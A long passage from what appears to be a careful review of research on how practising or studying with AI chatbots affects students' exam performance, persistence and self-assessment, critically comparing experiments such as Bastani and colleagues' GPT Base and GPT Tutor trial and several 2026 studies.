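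Trying first did not stop students from relying on the AI afterwards. About half of the deferred group improved their hints after reading GPT-4's, but 39 percent made changes that weakened them in some way, sometimes alongside improvements. One student had originally asked whether the program used the right column and what that column represented, but the revised hint named the correct column, leaving the other person nothing to work out. Another student deleted a correct fix, possibly because GPT-4 had not mentioned it. In both groups with AI help, most students missed the mistakes that GPT-4 missed, including a trivial one where the program rounded its output to five decimal places against the instructions.

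The students who worked alone were the keenest to repeat the exercise and valued it most as debugging practice, but in nearly half of their hints they had found nothing wrong with a program that contained mistakes. They had no easy way to discover this because nobody gave students feedback on their hints. The deferred group had another hint to compare with their own, which is probably the strongest metacognitive argument for that design. Singh and colleagues suggest that students who struggle with a problem before getting help have a better idea of how hard it is.

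### What has changed since GPT-4

GPT-4 consistently gave correct explanations of the four kinds of problem in Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, so newer, more accurate models would not change that result much. They matter more for tasks like debugging, where GPT-4 often got things wrong. Singh and colleagues expect that better models and better instructions would remove much of the repetition and over-explaining in students' hints. A stronger model would also miss fewer mistakes, so students who relied on it would hand in better hints, but they would not necessarily be any better at finding mistakes themselves.

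The more important change for students is that the AI now holds a conversation instead of supplying a paragraph. *Beyond the AI Tutor* tested this in 2026 using GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Everyone first attempted a practice problem. The comparison group then moved on without feedback, while the others spent five minutes in a chat. One group talked with an AI tutor that gave hints rather than solutions, another talked with two simulated students, and a third talked with the tutor and both students. The model was instructed to make arithmetic slips as one student and to misunderstand concepts as the other. After a minute of Tetris, everyone took an unaided test. Accuracy was about 42 percent in the comparison group, 48 percent with the simulated students, 59 percent with the tutor and 65 percent with all three.

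The tutor's advantage over no help was statistically significant. Adding the simulated students raised scores by another six points, which could easily be chance. Only 315 of 614 recruits passed the researchers' attention and authenticity checks, about half the planned sample, and the planned statistical analysis failed, so the researchers used simpler comparisons. The comparison group never saw the right answer and spent less time on the mathematics, so the study compares an AI tutor with no help at all. Because everyone tried first, the study can't be used to measure how much the attempt itself contributed.

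About 70 percent of the people who talked only with the simulated students said they had learned something, compared with 43 percent of the group without help, but their test scores were not reliably better. They also found the test easier than the comparison group did. Watching someone else make mistakes may have made them feel more competent than they were.

In most of these experiments, the software made students try first. An ordinary chatbot will answer a student who hasn't tried anything, so getting the benefit of trying first depends on the student or whoever sets up the tool.

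The evidence on lasting learning is still thin too. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added AI help to mathematics practice software and found it most useful just after a mistake. Students were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to return to a correct answer, although they spent longer on each question. On a delayed test, the most encouraging gains came when the AI was part of a routine that required students to master each skill. Those gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material from the first exercise, which students had already practised.

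## Mathematics practice with a chatbot, then an exam without one

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely cited experiment with nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. For mathematics practice, some classes used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, which students could ask for the answer before trying a problem themselves. Others used a version instructed to hold back the answer. All the students then took a test without AI.

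### Practice and exam in one lesson

Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. A teacher first reviewed a topic, such as combinatorics, and solved an example or two on the board. Students then practised on a set of problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. For every exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea, so the exam mostly measured whether students could repeat what they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

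Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, and each class stayed in its group for all four sessions. The school places students in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. That left 839 students. Randomising a few dozen classes gives less precise results than randomising the same number of students individually, and the researchers' calculations allow for this. Graduate students from outside the school marked the work so that teachers' expectations would not affect the scores.

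During practice, the control group had the textbook and their notes. The *GPT Base* group also had laptops with a chat window to GPT-4. The researchers had given GPT-4 the problem and told it to act as a tutor and follow the student's instructions carefully. The *GPT Tutor* group had the same window, but the researchers also gave GPT-4 the correct solution, a list of common mistakes and teachers' advice on responding to them. They told it to ask for the student's own work before helping, to start with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. It could tell students whether an answer was right.

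One problem asked for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. A student who asked GPT Base for the answer would usually get a full solution. GPT Tutor had notes to first ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines and to watch for students who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

The table shows average scores out of 100. Each AI group's score is the control group's average plus the difference that Bastani and colleagues estimated for that group after adjusting for students' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions.

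| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI for the two GPT groups | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. These percentages are relative to low starting scores, so the exam loss was about five points out of 100 (roughly 0.2 SD). The true loss could plausibly be from one to ten points, and the estimate from the researchers' simpler, preregistered comparison was 3.5. The evidence that GPT Base lowered exam scores is fairly strong, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

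Students who practiced with GPT Tutor scored almost the same on the exam as the control group, and the estimate makes a loss of more than about three points, or a gain of more than about two, unlikely. So they seem to have learned about as much as students with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. The gap between assisted performance and learning was far wider than in Maier and colleagues' fractions experiment.

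The GPT Base result is more surprising because the exam was in the same lesson as the practice. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders fell behind only on the later test, so the GPT Base group might have kept up if they had read the explanations carefully. They were already behind, which suggests that many of them didn't. The experiment had no later exam, so it can't show whether the loss grew or faded.

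### Copied answers and wrong answers

GPT Base could have harmed students because they copied its answers without thinking, or because they learned wrong methods from it, since GPT-4 was often wrong about these problems. When Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51 percent of the time. It used a wrong method in 42 percent of its answers and made an arithmetic mistake in 8 percent.

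The students' messages suggest copying. In the first session, 38 percent of the GPT Base group's opening messages on a problem repeated the question and another 29 percent asked for the answer. By the fourth session, the two together still made up 62 percent. In the GPT Tutor group, the most common opening message by the fourth session was the student's own attempt at an answer, at 24 percent. These students also sent more messages per problem and spent 13 percent more time with the tool.

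Students also had an incentive to copy, because the practice score counted towards the final grade, as it does with much real homework. The control group could not copy in this way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the GPT Base students would have copied less if practice had been ungraded.

Bastani and colleagues' second argument relies on GPT-4's mistakes. Students with GPT Base did worse on practice problems that GPT-4 got wrong more often, and arithmetic mistakes lowered their scores about as much as wrong methods did. If students had followed the working, they should have caught more of the arithmetic mistakes, because they knew arithmetic fairly well. If they had been learning GPT-4's methods, one would also expect its wrong methods to affect their scores on the matching exam problem, but there was no statistically significant effect.

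This second argument is weaker than the evidence from the messages. The estimated exam loss was 3.5 points on problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly and about 6.5 points on problems where it always used a wrong method. Neither the 3.5-point loss nor the difference between the two estimates was statistically significant. There was also weak evidence that arithmetic mistakes carried over to the exam. Copying is probably the main cause of the loss, but GPT-4's mistakes could account for part of it.

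The distinction matters because chatbots have become more accurate since 2023, which would reduce the harm from wrong answers but not the harm from copying.

### What the students thought they had learned

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done on the exam. The GPT Base group scored lower than the control group but did not rate their learning or exam performance any lower. The GPT Tutor group rated their own exam performance higher than the control group rated theirs, although the two groups' scores were the same.

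In Fernandes and colleagues' experiments, people misjudged work they had done with ChatGPT's help. The Turkish students misjudged an exam they had just taken alone. They had not seen their marks, and the practice may have given them a misleading impression of how much they knew. If Hanna has a page of correct answers in front of her, she has less reason to think she needs to go over the topic again.

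Students gave these ratings on five-point scales, which measure calibration less exactly than a predicted score would. The amount of exam time students said they would give up for AI help is a second sign that they overvalued it. The GPT Base group offered about two minutes more than the control group, and the GPT Tutor group almost four minutes more. That could be a sensible choice for a student who only wants a better exam mark, because AI would have helped with that.

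Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the harm to exam scores varied with students' earlier grades or access to private tutoring. Students with lower earlier grades gained more from GPT Base during practice, which narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, but the gap returned on the exam. The laboratory research suggests that being given a solution should do the most harm to students who could have worked it out themselves. This experiment did not support that idea, although it could have missed a moderate difference.

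### What GPT Tutor changed

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways, so withholding the answer may not be what made it safe. It had the correct solution, so it rarely misled students, and it had the teachers' notes on mistakes, so its feedback was more specific. It also withheld the answer, prompted students for their work and confirmed correct answers. Any of these differences could have prevented the loss, and the extra time students spent with the tool may have helped too.

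Separating them would take at least two more groups. One group would use a chatbot that had the correct solutions and still gave them out on request. If those students did as badly on the exam as the GPT Base group, the chatbot's wrong answers could not be the explanation. The other group would use a chatbot that held back answers but had neither the solutions nor the teachers' notes, which would show how much the notes added.

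GPT Tutor also differed from the chatbots students can open at home. Teachers wrote solutions and advice for each practice problem, and staff in the room made sure students didn't use other websites. Contractor and Reyes similarly argue that experiments with customised tutors reveal less about the chatbots students actually use. GPT Base was closer to those chatbots, but it also came with the problem already loaded.

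A later randomised trial comes closer to testing the instructions alone. It included 583 students in twelve analytics courses at Chinese universities, according to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* by Li, Liu and Ye (2026). During practice, students used a search engine, a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with about 200 words of extra instructions. These told it to help students break down the problem, to supply background knowledge and not to give the final answer. Students then took the exam on paper, without any tools.

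The students with the standard chatbot scored 7.1 points higher than the search-engine group in practice and 4.2 points lower on the exam. This matches the pattern in the Turkish study, but in a different subject and with older students. The students with the guided version scored 9.2 points higher than the search-engine group on the exam, and according to the review, the benefit was still there weeks later. The review gives raw points without standard deviations, so these effects are hard to compare in size with Bastani and colleagues'.

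In this trial, a paragraph of general instructions was enough to turn a loss in exam scores into a gain, without anyone writing notes for each problem. The teachers' notes are therefore less likely to have been the essential part of GPT Tutor. The trial doesn't show which instruction mattered, since background knowledge or a breakdown of the problem might have helped even if the chatbot had also given the answer. Students with the guided version also spent 49 percent longer on each problem. Among them, those who practiced longer scored higher on the exam, but this wasn't true of students with the standard chatbot, which suggests that spending more time reading finished solutions helps little. However, students chose how long to spend, and the more motivated ones may have spent longer.

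Differences between the comparison groups may partly explain why the guided version beat its comparison group while GPT Tutor only matched its own. The Turkish control group worked from a textbook and their own notes, right after a lesson on the topic, whereas a search engine can lead students to worked solutions as well as explanations. The students also differed. In the analytics trial, those who already knew more about the course gained more from the guided version, which fits Bjork and Bjork's condition that a difficulty helps only when the learner can overcome it. Undergraduates may have been better able to do that than Turkish students who scored around 30 out of 100.

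Students rated the guided version more useful but used the standard one about 13 percent more. Left to choose, they may not pick the version they learn most from.

### Homework when nobody assigns the tool

In both experiments, researchers chose the tool and students used it for a short time. Two large studies from 2026 look at what happened when students used chatbots on their own initiative over months or years. Neither randomised AI use, so their results depend much more on a fair comparison.

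Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students whether they used generative AI and when they had started, and teachers told them to check their registration date for each app. The researchers combined the answers with up to 30 months of homework and exam records. The study was therefore observational and relied on self-reported AI use.

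The researchers compared changes in scores. If Hanna had started using a chatbot in January, they would take the change in her scores since December and subtract the change over the same months among students who never started. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, removes any fixed difference between the two groups. It gives the right answer only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI.

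After about six months of use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Losses built up more slowly on the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material. Among students who had started at least two years earlier, they reached 24 percent on the high school exam and 18 percent on the college exam.

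Strömberg and colleagues describe their 20 percent loss as similar in size to the 17 percent loss in Bastani and colleagues, but the comparison is misleading because a percentage of the average score depends on how hard the test is and how widely the scores spread. In mathematics, the Chinese loss was 22 percent, or 0.84 SD, which is about four times the Turkish loss in SD terms. It would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 20th. Months of copied homework could well do more damage than four lessons, but this is a surprisingly large effect for a cut in homework time equal to only 5 or 6 percent of a student's weekly study. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study, and that students who outsource weekend homework probably outsource other tasks too.

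A student who falls ill or loses interest in school might start using a chatbot to keep up, and her exam scores would then drop even if the chatbot did no harm. Strömberg and colleagues looked for falls that large among students who weren't using AI, and found only five whose average score had dropped by more than 20 percent over six months. Users and non-users also had almost identical scores before the users started. Problems like illness are therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss. However, students dated their own first use from memory or from an app, and some may have placed it around the time they remembered their grades slipping, so I would trust the direction of the result more than its size.

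The losses were larger for students who reported more AI use. Monthly exam scores fell by about 5 percent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week and by 30 percent for those who used it for five hours or more. Scores fell by 24 percent for students in the top third on earlier exams and by 16 percent for those in the bottom third. Unlike the Turkish result, this pattern fits the idea that being given answers does the most harm to students who could have produced their own.

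How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered a great deal. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished the average assignment in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without AI, which Strömberg and colleagues treat as a sign of outsourcing. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes had better homework scores than non-users who took equally long, and about the same exam scores. Contractor and Reyes distinguish the time a student spends learning from how much she learns in that time. AI seems to have reduced the time without changing how much students learned per minute. Strömberg and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, because students chose how long to work. The slower users had average exam scores before they started using AI, so they were not just the strongest students, but they may have had stricter parents or known better how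 to use the tool.

The loss after five months of use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, and it shrank similarly for a fixed group of early adopters. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may be adapting. Chatbots also became more accurate over those years, which would also reduce the loss if wrong answers had caused part of it. Because a 16 percent loss remained, better accuracy alone probably won't solve the problem.

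### Word problems and graph problems

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, without randomising or observing students' use of AI. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds. Graph problems require them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, so a chatbot is much less convenient. If students were outsourcing their work, the time they spent should have fallen for word problems but not for graph problems.

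Researchers analysed 3.2 million attempts at problems from 2015 to 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31 percent among high-school students, 27 percent among college students and 9 percent among middle-school students. There was no detectable change in grade 5, where children probably have less freedom to use chatbots. On a college placement test that uses the same platform, students also sped up on word problems when they were unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. If they had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have sped up in both settings.

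To measure learning, Rismanchian and colleagues used supervised placement tests, which students often take after practising on the platform. Most questions on these tests depend on the student's earlier answers, so the researchers kept only the one question in thirty that the software picks at random, which left 6,698 answers. AI use was not randomized. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, with a plausible range from 2 to 44 percent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

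A 25 percent fall in the odds would lower a student's chance of being right from 80 percent to 75 percent, because the odds would go from 4:1 to 3:1. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column on the research, describes a much larger drop, from about 80 percent correct to about 60. Those figures come from a chart of raw averages. The 25 percent estimate adjusts for which questions came up and for changes that affected both kinds of problem, so it is the better guide to the effect AI may have had.

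Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use explains the whole pattern. But the rise on unsupervised tests mainly shows that students used AI during those tests. The fall on supervised tests could have a separate cause, such as weaker reading, which would hurt word problems more than graphs. There is some evidence against a separate cause. Results on the two kinds of problem did not diverge significantly on supervised tests before ChatGPT's release, and students did not take longer over word problems afterwards. But there were so few answers that a slow earlier decline would be hard to detect.

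The practice times and the test results also come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their word problems were the ones who later got them wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS.

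## What happens to monitoring and persistence when a chatbot answers

A student who scores worse on an exam after practising with a chatbot may have learned less mathematics, stopped checking her own work, or become quicker to give up, and the score alone doesn't show which. Two groups of researchers tried to observe these habits directly. One logged what students did while they revised an essay, and the other counted how often people gave up on a problem once they no longer had the AI.

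### How students revised with ChatGPT

In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave 117 university students a writing task in a laboratory in the summer of 2023. Students had two hours to read about AI and two approaches to teaching, and to write a short essay in English, their second language, on what education might look like in 2035. They could see the marking criteria throughout. They then had an hour to revise.

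The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups, which differed only in the help they got during the revision hour. The first group got no help. The second could chat with GPT-4, which had the readings, the criteria and the student's essay, and was told to give advice without writing the essay. The third could chat with an experienced teacher of academic writing. The fourth had a set of checklist tools that gave feedback on grammar, style, originality and content, and some of these tools also ran on GPT-4.

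Software logged every page view, click and keystroke, and the researchers used fixed rules to translate the logs into learning processes. Opening the instructions or the criteria counted as *orientation*, using a planning tool as *planning*, looking at the timer as *monitoring*, and going from the essay to the criteria and back as *evaluation*. Other categories covered reading and working on the text. Logs capture what students do more reliably than asking them afterwards, but they are only loosely linked to what students think, since a bored student who looks at the timer is also recorded as monitoring.

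In the first two hours, the groups worked in much the same way. In the revision hour, the three groups with help worked on their text more and went back to the instructions and criteria more often than the group without help. Students with ChatGPT or the teacher reread the source material less. The groups did about equal amounts of planning and monitoring, and only the checklist group did more evaluation.

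Fan and colleagues also modelled the order of these processes, estimating how likely each one was to follow each of the others. If Hanna went back to the criteria after three out of every ten spells of writing, the probability of going from writing to the criteria would be 0.3. Students with ChatGPT tended to return to it after almost anything else they did, and often looped between ChatGPT, their own text and evaluating their work. Students without help and students with the human teacher moved more between their text, the readings and the instructions. Those with the teacher also went more often from the instructions to evaluating their work.

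| | No help | ChatGPT | Human teacher | Checklist tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay before revision (out of 25) | 14.7 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| Essay after revision | 16.3 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Gain on knowledge test (percentage points) | 20 | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| Score on transfer test | 79% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Students' rating of their own effort (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The ChatGPT group's essays improved by 3.6 points, about two points more than any other group's, including the group with the human teacher, and that difference was statistically significant. However, the ChatGPT group had started about a point behind, so its final essays were less than one point better than those of students who had no help. Fan and colleagues also noticed some students pasting in example sentences from ChatGPT, despite the instructions meant to prevent ChatGPT from writing for them.

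The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about AI in education or in how well they did on a transfer test about AI in healthcare. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect on learning, because all the students had spent two hours reading the same material on their own, and the help came only in the last hour, when they were polishing a text. The transfer test was also poorly suited to detecting differences. One task was to give an example of how hospitals can use AI, which many students could probably have done without taking part in the experiment.

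### Whether "laziness" is the right word

Fan and colleagues define *metacognitive laziness* as depending on AI, handing the regulation of one's learning over to it, and connecting that regulation less well to the task. They suggest that ChatGPT may trigger it. Their data support the dependence part of the definition, because the ChatGPT group relied mainly on the chatbot to improve the essay.

The students who used ChatGPT did not seem lazy in the ordinary sense. They returned to the instructions more often than the group without help, and planned and monitored about as much. They were also more likely to go from planning to reading than either the group without help or the group with the teacher. On a motivation questionnaire, they reported about as much effort as the other students. The students without help reported the least interest in the task, but none of the differences in motivation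 were statistically significant.

The checklist group's lead in evaluation is also partly due to the coding rules. These counted a click on the checklist after writing as evaluation, but any use of ChatGPT as "other", even if a student was asking it to check whether her essay covered all three topics. The ChatGPT group may therefore have done more evaluation than its logs suggest.

The difference in sequences has a similar problem. The probabilities of everything a student might do next must add up to one, so if she often turns to a chatbot, the combined probability of her other steps has to fall. Students without help had nobody to turn to. The comparison with the group that had a teacher is fairer, because both groups had a chat window, but ChatGPT answered within 30 seconds, while a person typing replies may have been slower and left students more time to reread. Fan and colleagues highlighted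 every difference of more than 10 percent between the groups' sequences, but that cutoff doesn't show which differences chance could have produced.

So the experiment shows that students who had a chatbot consulted it instead of the readings, but not that they had become less willing or less able to judge their own work. To test that, the researchers would have had to take ChatGPT away and ask the students to revise another essay. Fan and colleagues list the lack of a proper measure of metacognitive laziness among their limitations.

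Each student in the experiment used ChatGPT for one hour-long session, and the experiment found no difference in motivation. Yan and colleagues restate the result more strongly, citing it as indicating that frequent use of generative AI can foster metacognitive laziness and that handing over metacognitive work can stunt intrinsic motivation.

### Giving up once the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did take the AI away. They ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 US adults, recruited online and paid for sessions of about 15 minutes.

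In the first experiment, people solved 15 fraction problems, which started with problems like 5/6 − 1/3 and became harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems, then did the last three without it. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The control group never had AI. In both groups, anyone who gave a wrong answer saw the correct solution.

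Each problem had a "skip" button, which the researchers used to measure giving up. They told people that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on their score, so people who tried and failed lost only time and effort. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a measure of persistence independent of ability. That claim is too strong, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has less reason to try. Skipping also overlaps with the measure of correct answers, since a skipped problem counted as wrong.

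| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with better controls | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that made the AI look worse. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking GPT-5. This rule removed few people from the AI group and many from the control group, so the AI group probably kept more weak students.

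Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second experiment. Everyone first took a short test without help, and the researchers left out those who got nothing right. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the test problems and removed it at the same point, in case the change on the screen was itself disruptive. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, or about 0.2 SD, but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The best-controlled experiment on fractions therefore supports the claim that people scored worse, but only weakly supports the claim that they gave up more.

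The third experiment used SAT-style questions about pairs of short texts. This time, an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. The difference in skipping was significant, but it amounts to roughly twenty skipped questions among 85 people in the AI group, against two or three among 83 in the control group. Dropping the two lowest scorers from the AI group lowered its skip rate from 8 to 6 percent, still significantly higher than the control group's.

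Maier and colleagues found a smaller loss on fractions, about 0.1 SD, which could have been chance. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where the plausible range was 0.03 to 0.36 SD. Together, these results suggest that a few minutes of practice with an AI that gives answers on request slightly lowers people's scores on a test straight afterwards.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in persistence. One is that people get used to finishing a problem in seconds, so the same problem feels slower and harder when they do it themselves. The other, which concerns metacognition, is that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, and may give up on problems they could have solved.

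A simpler explanation is that the AI group had less practice. The control group worked through the problems themselves, and one of the three test problems on fractions was identical to a practice problem. Hanna would be less likely to skip a problem she had worked out ten minutes earlier. To separate these explanations, researchers would need another group that saw the answers without asking an AI for them. If that group skipped as many problems as the AI group, the cause would be the missing practice, not an expectation of instant answers. Nobody knows yet whether the effect lasts even an hour, because the test came immediately after the practice.

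### Hints, answers and the trouble with correlations

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| | People | Correct without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Said they didn't use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

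People who asked for answers did worse than everyone else, and worse than they had on the short test at the start. People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, much as the Turkish students with GPT Tutor matched those with a textbook. This does not necessarily mean that hints are safe and answers are harmful.

However, people chose how to use the AI, so Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't necessarily show cause and effect. The four groups scored similarly on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could not have picked up moderate differences in skill or determination. The clearest sign of such differences is that people who had access to the AI but didn't use it solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems than the control group, even though both groups practised without help. They were probably better at fractions or more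 motivated from the start, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

A correlation drawn only from the people with access to the AI would have been misleading. Those who never used it beat those who asked for answers by 24 points, but the randomised comparison found a loss of only 6 points across the whole AI group. Even if all of that loss fell on the 61 percent who asked for answers, it would come to about 10 points each. More than half of the 24-point gap would then reflect who chose to ask for answers rather than the effect of asking.

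Surveys usually offer only a misleading comparison between students who use chatbots often and those who rarely do. Yan and colleagues cite research in which undergraduates who often used chatbots to learn their subject reported less autonomy in their learning than those who rarely did. Chatbots may have made them less independent, but students who struggle to organise their own studying may also be more likely to use chatbots, and a heavy workload could both reduce autonomy and increase chatbot use. Students who like to think of themselves as independent may also underreport their chatbot use, which would produce a correlation even if their actual use were unrelated to their autonomy.

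Surveying more students would make the correlation more precise but would not rule out any of these explanations. Following the same students over time, as Strömberg and colleagues did in China, helps establish which came first. Only random assignment removes the influence of who chooses to use the tool, and only for the choice the researchers control. Liu and colleagues, for example, could assign access to an AI, but not whether people asked it for hints.

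### Judging what one knows after studying with AI

Studying with AI could add to the errors that Nelson and Narens found in students' judgements of what they know. *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), a dissertation on statistics practice, describes how people who succeed with help may give themselves the credit and overestimate what they could do alone.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Klopukh (2026) tested how study guides written by ChatGPT affect such judgements. In the study, 273 undergraduates read six passages on science and social science for five minutes each. After each passage, they predicted what percentage of questions they would get right on a test. They then studied each passage for another five minutes in one of three ways, made a second prediction,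 and answered 13 multiple-choice questions on each passage.

One group only reread the passages. The second also had a ChatGPT study guide next to the text that outlined the main points. The third had the same outline with 20 blanks, and students filled each one by choosing from four options. Klopukh had ChatGPT write the guides without showing it the test questions, then corrected and adjusted them by hand. Students didn't chat with ChatGPT.

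All three groups did about equally well on the test, including on the questions that required connecting ideas. But they differed in how well they predicted their scores.

| Overestimate of own score (percentage points) | After first reading | After studying again |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the passage | 5 | 11 |
| Read a ChatGPT study guide | 8 | 15 |
| Filled in blanks in a ChatGPT study guide | 6 | 6 |

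Students took only one test, so the change from the first column to the second comes entirely from their predictions. Rereading the passage or reading the guide made students expect to score about six or seven points higher, while filling in the blanks didn't change their expectations. The blanks seem to have worked by preventing false confidence, perhaps by making students notice what they couldn't answer.

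The plain study guide, which had no blanks, made students about as overconfident as rereading did, with no statistically credible difference between the two. This suggests that the problem is not specific to AI, which fits Roediger and Karpicke's results on rereading. A clear AI summary is one more thing to read, and probably an easier one. Students enjoyed the plain guide most and rereading least, so Hanna might well pick the plain guide, although it would leave her the most overconfident.

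Klopukh also checked whether students could tell which passages they knew better, an ability closely related to metacognitive sensitivity. No group improved at this after the second round of studying. Students who filled in blanks were somewhat better at it than the others, but the evidence was weak. Filling in blanks helped students only on questions that asked for exactly the missing words.

Students can ask a chatbot anything, so using one may differ from reading a fixed guide. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared four chatbots with 85 participants, most of them students at European universities. The first chatbot gave a full answer, the second asked users to explain the idea back to it, the third presented counterarguments and alternative answers, and the fourth guided users in steps and held back the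 solution. Each person used one chatbot for two tasks, learning an academic concept and solving a logic puzzle about weighing coins, in either order. After each task they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher graded.

On the concept task, people with the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average and earned an average grade of 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the concept back rated themselves slightly lower, at 4.32, but earned 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining brought people's confidence closest to their real understanding. The two scales can't be compared directly, because we don't know what grade a person means by "4 out of 5". If both are converted to run from 0 to 100, people with the plain chatbot rated themselves at 91 and scored 63, while those who explained rated themselves at 83 and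 scored 79. The gap between rating and score is much smaller for those who explained, but its size depends on this way of converting the scales.

The difference in grades on the concept task was also not statistically significant. The clearest result came from the puzzle, where people with the step-by-step chatbot scored more than one standard deviation higher than those with the plain one. Both groups could get help from an AI throughout the task, and the researchers did not test them again later.

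Eleftheriou and colleagues had no group that studied without AI, so their experiment can't show that chatbots cause overconfidence, only that some designs may produce less of it than others. The designs also differed in more than one way. The plain chatbot gave longer answers and lacked the summaries and quizzes that the other three offered, and people using those three seem to have spent longer on the tasks.

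They also point out that the chatbot that asked for explanations left people feeling less capable despite doing well, so students may abandon a tool like that for one that makes them feel they have understood.

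## Studying a new topic with a chatbot and being tested days later

The Turkish students took their exam in the same lesson as their practice, and Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes. Tests that early can miss a loss that appears later, as Roediger and Karpicke's experiments on rereading showed. Two careful trials of chatbots used later tests, and their results seem to conflict. English teenagers remembered less of a text after studying it with a chatbot than after taking notes on it. American undergraduates allowed to use ChatGPT learned more about a new topic than those who weren't.

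### Chatbot or notes

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 405 students aged 14 and 15 in seven English secondary schools. Each student studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid in South Africa and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. Every student used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned students to take notes either with or without a chatbot.

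The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and had instructions to define words, explain concepts and summarise the passage. Students got some advice on active reading but weren't told there would be a test. They spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage.

Suppose Hanna is reading a passage about the missile crisis. If she takes notes on a notepad, she has to decide which of its fifty or so ideas to write down and how to word them. She can instead ask the chatbot for the five key points, as one student did, and read them.

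Three days later, the students answered 22 questions on each passage. Some asked for facts, some required students to connect ideas from different parts of the text or infer things it didn't state, and one asked them to write down everything they remembered. The analysis covers the 344 students who completed both sessions properly.

| Average score after three days | Chatbot alone | Notes alone | Chatbot alone | Chatbot and notes |
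|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *184 students* | *same students* | *160 students* | *same students* |
| Facts (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Comprehension (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

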